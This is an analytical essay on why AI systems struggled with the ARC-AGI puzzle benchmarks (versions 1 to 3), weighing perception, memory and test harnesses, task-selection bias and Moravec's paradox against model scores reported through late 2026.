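When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the models often misjudged even the size of the grid. They did better when they could write Python programs, because they used computer-vision software for some of the visual work. Models given the puzzles as text had little trouble with grid size. LeGris and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got the dimensions wrong in 10% of its incorrect answers when reading text, compared with about 27% for people on the evaluation puzzles.

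Poor visual perception is therefore a convincing explanation when a model works from pictures, but a weaker one for the official scores, which models mostly earned on grids given as numbers. It still has some force there, because Wang and colleagues agree with Patel that people would struggle with the digits too. But o3 scored slightly higher on numbers than people did on pictures, so Chollet seems to have been right that models can read small grids as text.

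Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state each rule in words. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Given the grids as numbers, Gemini proposed ranking the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and deleting the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer. A person looking at colours would be unlikely to consider it, since colours have no numerical order. Given pictures, the models often stated the intended rule but failed to produce the right grid. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract when they were given numbers and understated it when they were given pictures.

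*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small image-processing model trained only on ARC puzzles, with no language. The model processes patches of neighbouring cells and tracks their rows and columns. It is trained on shifted and enlarged copies of each grid so that it learns to recognise a shape wherever it appears. For each new puzzle, it is retrained on the examples before answering. One such model scored 54.5% on version 1, and several combined scored 60.4%, about what people scored in two tries (60.2%). The result shows that built-in assumptions about two-dimensional space can replace training on an enormous amount of text, but not that the difficulty was entirely visual, because the model also has to work out each puzzle's rule, which it does through retraining.

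Chollet and colleagues, who made ARC-AGI-2, attributed the difficulty for machines to reasoning. They tested models and found that they could consistently discover and apply a single global rule, but failed when several rules interacted, when the context decided how a rule applied, or when a shape stood for something else. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* similarly attributes the drop in scores from version 1 to version 2 to difficulty in combining known rules in new ways. Scores fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 for every type of system. But ARC-AGI-2 also has larger grids with more objects, which makes its puzzles harder to see as well as to reason about, and comparing the two versions cannot separate these effects.

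Even where perception was the obstacle for machines, the ARC puzzles are fairly different from Moravec's examples, because picking out shapes in a clean grid of coloured squares is closer to core knowledge than to the sensorimotor skill his robots lacked.

### Memory

ARC-AGI-3 adds a third possible cause of failure, because a player has to remember what it has already tried. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for these two models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came later, reached only 7.8%. OpenAI found this puzzling, since the same model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. (It holds that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice.)

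OpenAI traced much of the difficulty to the harness, the software around a model during a test that controls what information it receives, what it retains and how it acts. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still received a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also started dropping the oldest moves.

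In July 2026 OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retained reasoning lets the model keep what it worked out earlier, and compaction summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and it produced only a sixth as much text. It read the frames as text in both cases, so its visual ability had not changed.

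The foundation had already concluded, on less clear evidence, that perception was not what limited models on ARC-AGI-3. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. That harness let the model run Python code on its record of the game, so the code may have handled some of the perception, as it did for o3 on ConceptARC.

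The foundation used the Duke result mainly to argue against special harnesses. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the Duke harness, so a harness developed on a few known games did not help reliably on others. Chollet made the same objection in 2019, that engineers end up solving the test for the machine. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that a common harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. The common harness leaves each model to decide what to write down for later, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

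The argument about engineers does not apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain nothing about the games and are used in the company's ordinary products. The argument about comparing companies is stronger, but it does not justify comparing AI with people. ARC Prize states that people and AI received identical information, yet people could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, while the test software erased GPT-5.6 Sol's plans between moves. The model's 13.3% was therefore poor evidence about any ability that evolution might have refined. ARC Prize now reports results under both kinds of harness, and the choice still mattered for the later GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% under one and 99.9% under the other.

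## Does a gap between people and machines show that AI lacks something?

ARC Prize infers from its benchmarks that AI lacks certain abilities. In the March 2025 announcement of ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, 2025), Greg Kamradt wrote that tasks which are easy for people and hard for AI expose "capability gaps that do not spontaneously emerge from 'scaling up'", meaning from training larger models of the same kind on more data. Under the announcement's definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist when nobody can find such tasks any more.

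Chollet had proposed much the same criterion in December 2024, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. He wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. A perfect score on one benchmark cannot meet this criterion, because designers can write another. Even if designers stop finding such tasks, there may still be some they haven't thought of.

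Kamradt's inference combines a claim that AI currently cannot do something people can with a prediction that scaling will not fix this. Scaling could close a real gap, so the prediction needs its own evidence.

### Selection

In an essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that AI researchers discuss a selected set of tasks, so such gaps may not reflect a general pattern. To test the broad reading of Moravec's paradox, he says, one would sample tasks of all kinds and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for AI. As far as he could find, nobody had done this. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, which are good tests of progress, and tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, which make useful products.

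Researchers pay little attention to problems that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Programmers solve thousands of the easy ones, such as measuring how bright an image is, and this attracts little notice. Few serious researchers work on the hard ones, such as picking hit songs, because those who try make no progress.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, spread evenly:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
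|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people | 25 | 25 |

In an evenly balanced table like this, the correlation is the share of tasks on which people and AI agree minus the share on which they differ, or 50/100 − 50/100 = 0. Knowing that people find a task easy therefore doesn't help predict whether AI does. If we drop the two boxes where people and AI agree, they differ on all 50 remaining tasks, and the correlation is −1.

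Omitting only some of the dull tasks can also produce a negative correlation. If researchers notice only five tasks in each of the dull boxes, the correlation is (10 − 50)/60, or about −0.67. The true correlation could be strongly positive. With 40 tasks in each dull box and ten in each interesting one, it is +0.6, but a researcher who looked only at the interesting boxes would still find −1.

Memory can produce the same distortion. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They remember a computer that beats a chess champion but cannot pick up the pieces more easily than one that adds single digits. This bias would exist even if researchers studied a fair sample of tasks. Both arguments still leave the weaker lesson that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines.

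*CogToM* (2026) comes close to the graph Narayanan wanted, though only for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want or perceive. Its authors plotted the average accuracy of language models on each type of task against how often two human experts agreed on the answers. On most types the two figures were similar. In one cluster, the experts agreed on more than 90% of the questions while the models averaged between 30% and 80%, and on tasks labelled "Percept" the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30%. The authors call this cluster Moravec's paradox. On their own graph it is the exception. (Agreement between experts is an imperfect measure of ease, since two experts can agree on a hard question.)

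### How ARC Prize chose its tasks

ARC-AGI draws on one box of the table by design. Chollet and colleagues say that version 2 targets what is feasible for people "but still out of reach for AI". They excluded puzzles that fewer than two testers could solve, which removed many that were hard for both people and AI. They kept the excluded puzzles as possible material for a more extreme test.

They did less to screen puzzles against AI, and the method differed between versions. Chollet published version 1 in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so he could not have picked puzzles because GPT-3 or any later model failed them. For version 2, the foundation removed from the scored sets every puzzle that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved. Chollet and colleagues report that the winner of that contest solved 20% of the private puzzles, but that all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force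 search. The foundation also studied where reasoning models went wrong and designed new puzzles around those weaknesses. In its account of the selection, it does not mention testing each candidate puzzle on current models and dropping the ones they solved.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes screening version 3's levels so that, except in the opening ones, a program pressing buttons at random should win no more than once in 10,000 tries. The foundation also released a few games early and used AI results on them to check its design. The best entry in that preview scored 12.58% on hidden games and relied on trying as many actions as it could.

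The low scores at launch were therefore partly a result of how the tasks were chosen, but Kamradt's argument requires only that some such failures exist. A gap between people and machines can be real even if somebody went looking for it. Similarly, a company that tests the parts of its software most likely to break will find real bugs, although it will overestimate how often the software breaks.

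Choosing puzzles because models fail them makes it harder to identify why the models fail. Some of the failures will come from the format or the test software, as happened when the harness for version 3 deleted the models' plans. Kamradt's prediction about scaling concerns the cause of the failures, and the later scores are the best available test of that prediction.

### How quickly the gaps closed

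The main results for general-purpose models are:

| Version | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 87.5% |
| 2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| 2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with an adapted harness |
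| 3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with an adapted harness |

Version 1 supports Kamradt best. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet GPT-4o still solved only one puzzle in twenty. GPT-4.5, a later model that also answered without a reasoning stage, reached 10.3%. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models of that type still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. But simple search programs had together solved about half of the private puzzles in 2020, so language models lacked something that other machines already had in part.

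The later gaps closed much faster. The gap lasted about five years on version 1, twenty months on version 2, and less than six months on version 3 if one accepts the adapted harness. At the launch of version 2, ARC Prize estimated that o3 might reach 15–20% at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle.

By late 2026 contestants could get high scores on version 2 without the largest models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the contest results that the foundation released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed the foundation's 85% target, and all the winning systems can run offline. Tufa Labs won the version 3 contest with 72.56%, and no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

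### What the solvers added

Chollet thought o3 had an ability that earlier language models lacked. They could only fetch stored solutions, he believed, whereas o3 could combine them into new ones while working on a puzzle. He guessed that o3 wrote out many possible chains of reasoning and that a second model judged which were promising. He concluded that "architecture is everything" and that further progress would depend on new ideas.

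This overstates what the test showed. The preview of o3 scored 75.7% at its lower-compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, so scaling helped once the new method was in place. OpenAI had also trained the model on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI later released was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting. That is still ten times GPT-4o's score, so reasoning before answering mattered.

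Whether Kamradt was right depends on what counts as scaling. If it means enlarging the language models of 2019–2024, the version 1 results support Kamradt. If it also includes giving a reasoning model more computation and practice, the rise in version 2 scores may itself be a result of scaling. The scores cannot settle this because they do not distinguish a new method from more of an old one.

Much like Hackett, the foundation suspects that practice on generated puzzles explains part of the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that a model could invent the puzzles, solve them and train on its own successful reasoning. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's colour numbering (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt contained neither the numbering nor the name ARC-AGI. The model had evidently seen ARC material in training, but it could have learned the colour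 code from the public puzzles alone. The example is therefore only weak evidence that the model was trained on generated puzzles, and it doesn't show how much such training would raise a score.

Very different systems have solved substantial parts of version 2, which is not what one would expect if it measured a single ability that they all lack. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest rule fitting the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined it with NVARC, which won in 2025, the two together scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69%.

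In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard with a freely available language model. Several copies of the model worked separately on a puzzle, and each wrote and tested a program to turn the inputs into the outputs. Another stage then inspected the programs and revised the answers. Frieder credits the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

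Programs of this kind were even more useful on version 3. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which a model writes a small simulation of the game it is playing:

1. One function reduces the screen to the few facts that matter. In a game about pushing a block, for example, these might be the positions of the block and the target, in place of all 4,096 cells.
2. Another function predicts how those facts will change after a given action.
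3. After each turn the model compares the prediction with what happened, and revises the code if they differ.
4. Once the predictions are reliable, the model searches for a winning sequence inside the simulation, where moves cost nothing.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games by itself and 85.1% in this harness. The older GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% with the same kind of support, so the model mattered as well as the harness.

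Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a similar method and got 95.35% from GPT-5.6 Sol and about 99% from two Claude models, without changing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They replayed any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which inflates the scores a little. They also used only the easier public games. Even so, models that had looked almost helpless evidently had most of the abilities they needed.

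These harnesses provide something like what Chollet said in 2024 was missing from o3. He complained that o3 wrote its plans in ordinary language, so it could not run them to see whether they worked. A simulation in code can be run and checked. By that standard the harnesses did add something that was missing, but people supplied it by telling the model how to investigate a game. That is why the foundation refuses to count such scores as progress towards AGI.

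GPT-6 Astra weakens that objection. ARC Prize found that, under the foundation's own harness, the model represented the games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them and planning its moves. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted something like this in the spring, arguing that good ideas tend to move from outside harnesses into the models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a way of prompting models before OpenAI built it into o1.

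The harness still makes a large difference, and not only for OpenAI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% on an adapted one, according to Faisal. The adapted harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and it would be odd to call that a new form of intelligence. Scores on the standard harness also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead, and this is better evidence that the models themselves improved.

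### What is still hard

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal writes that it will address an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than just applying known ones. He does not say whether ordinary people must find the tasks easy. The foundation could keep that rule, since people often improvise small solutions that nobody taught them. But if the tasks need ideas that few people would have, they will be hard for both people and AI, and an AI's failure will no longer be the kind of gap that Kamradt based his inference on.

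In their comments on the year, the organisers said AI had shown that it could work exhaustively through open problems once somebody had formalised them, and gave as an example the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Presumably they expect AI to have more trouble with problems that nobody has yet stated precisely.

Chollet's criterion, taken literally, also covers tasks that need a body, and among these it is easier to find ones that people do without effort and machines do badly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is a great improvement on the block-handling robots that Moravec described, but the robot still failed about once in 25 attempts, and a production line is far more orderly than a home.

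General-purpose models do worse. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and set it ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 test episodes. That same month, it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted harness. Moravec would have expected the model to do worse at controlling a body than at solving puzzles. But the robot test counts successes, while ARC-AGI-3 scores efficient play, and the size of the lag is unknown without a human result on the same ten tasks.

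Narayanan warns that Moravec's paradox gives "false comfort" about robots, because people assume that progress on a hard problem must be slow. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a reason to take this warning seriously. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and only about two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.
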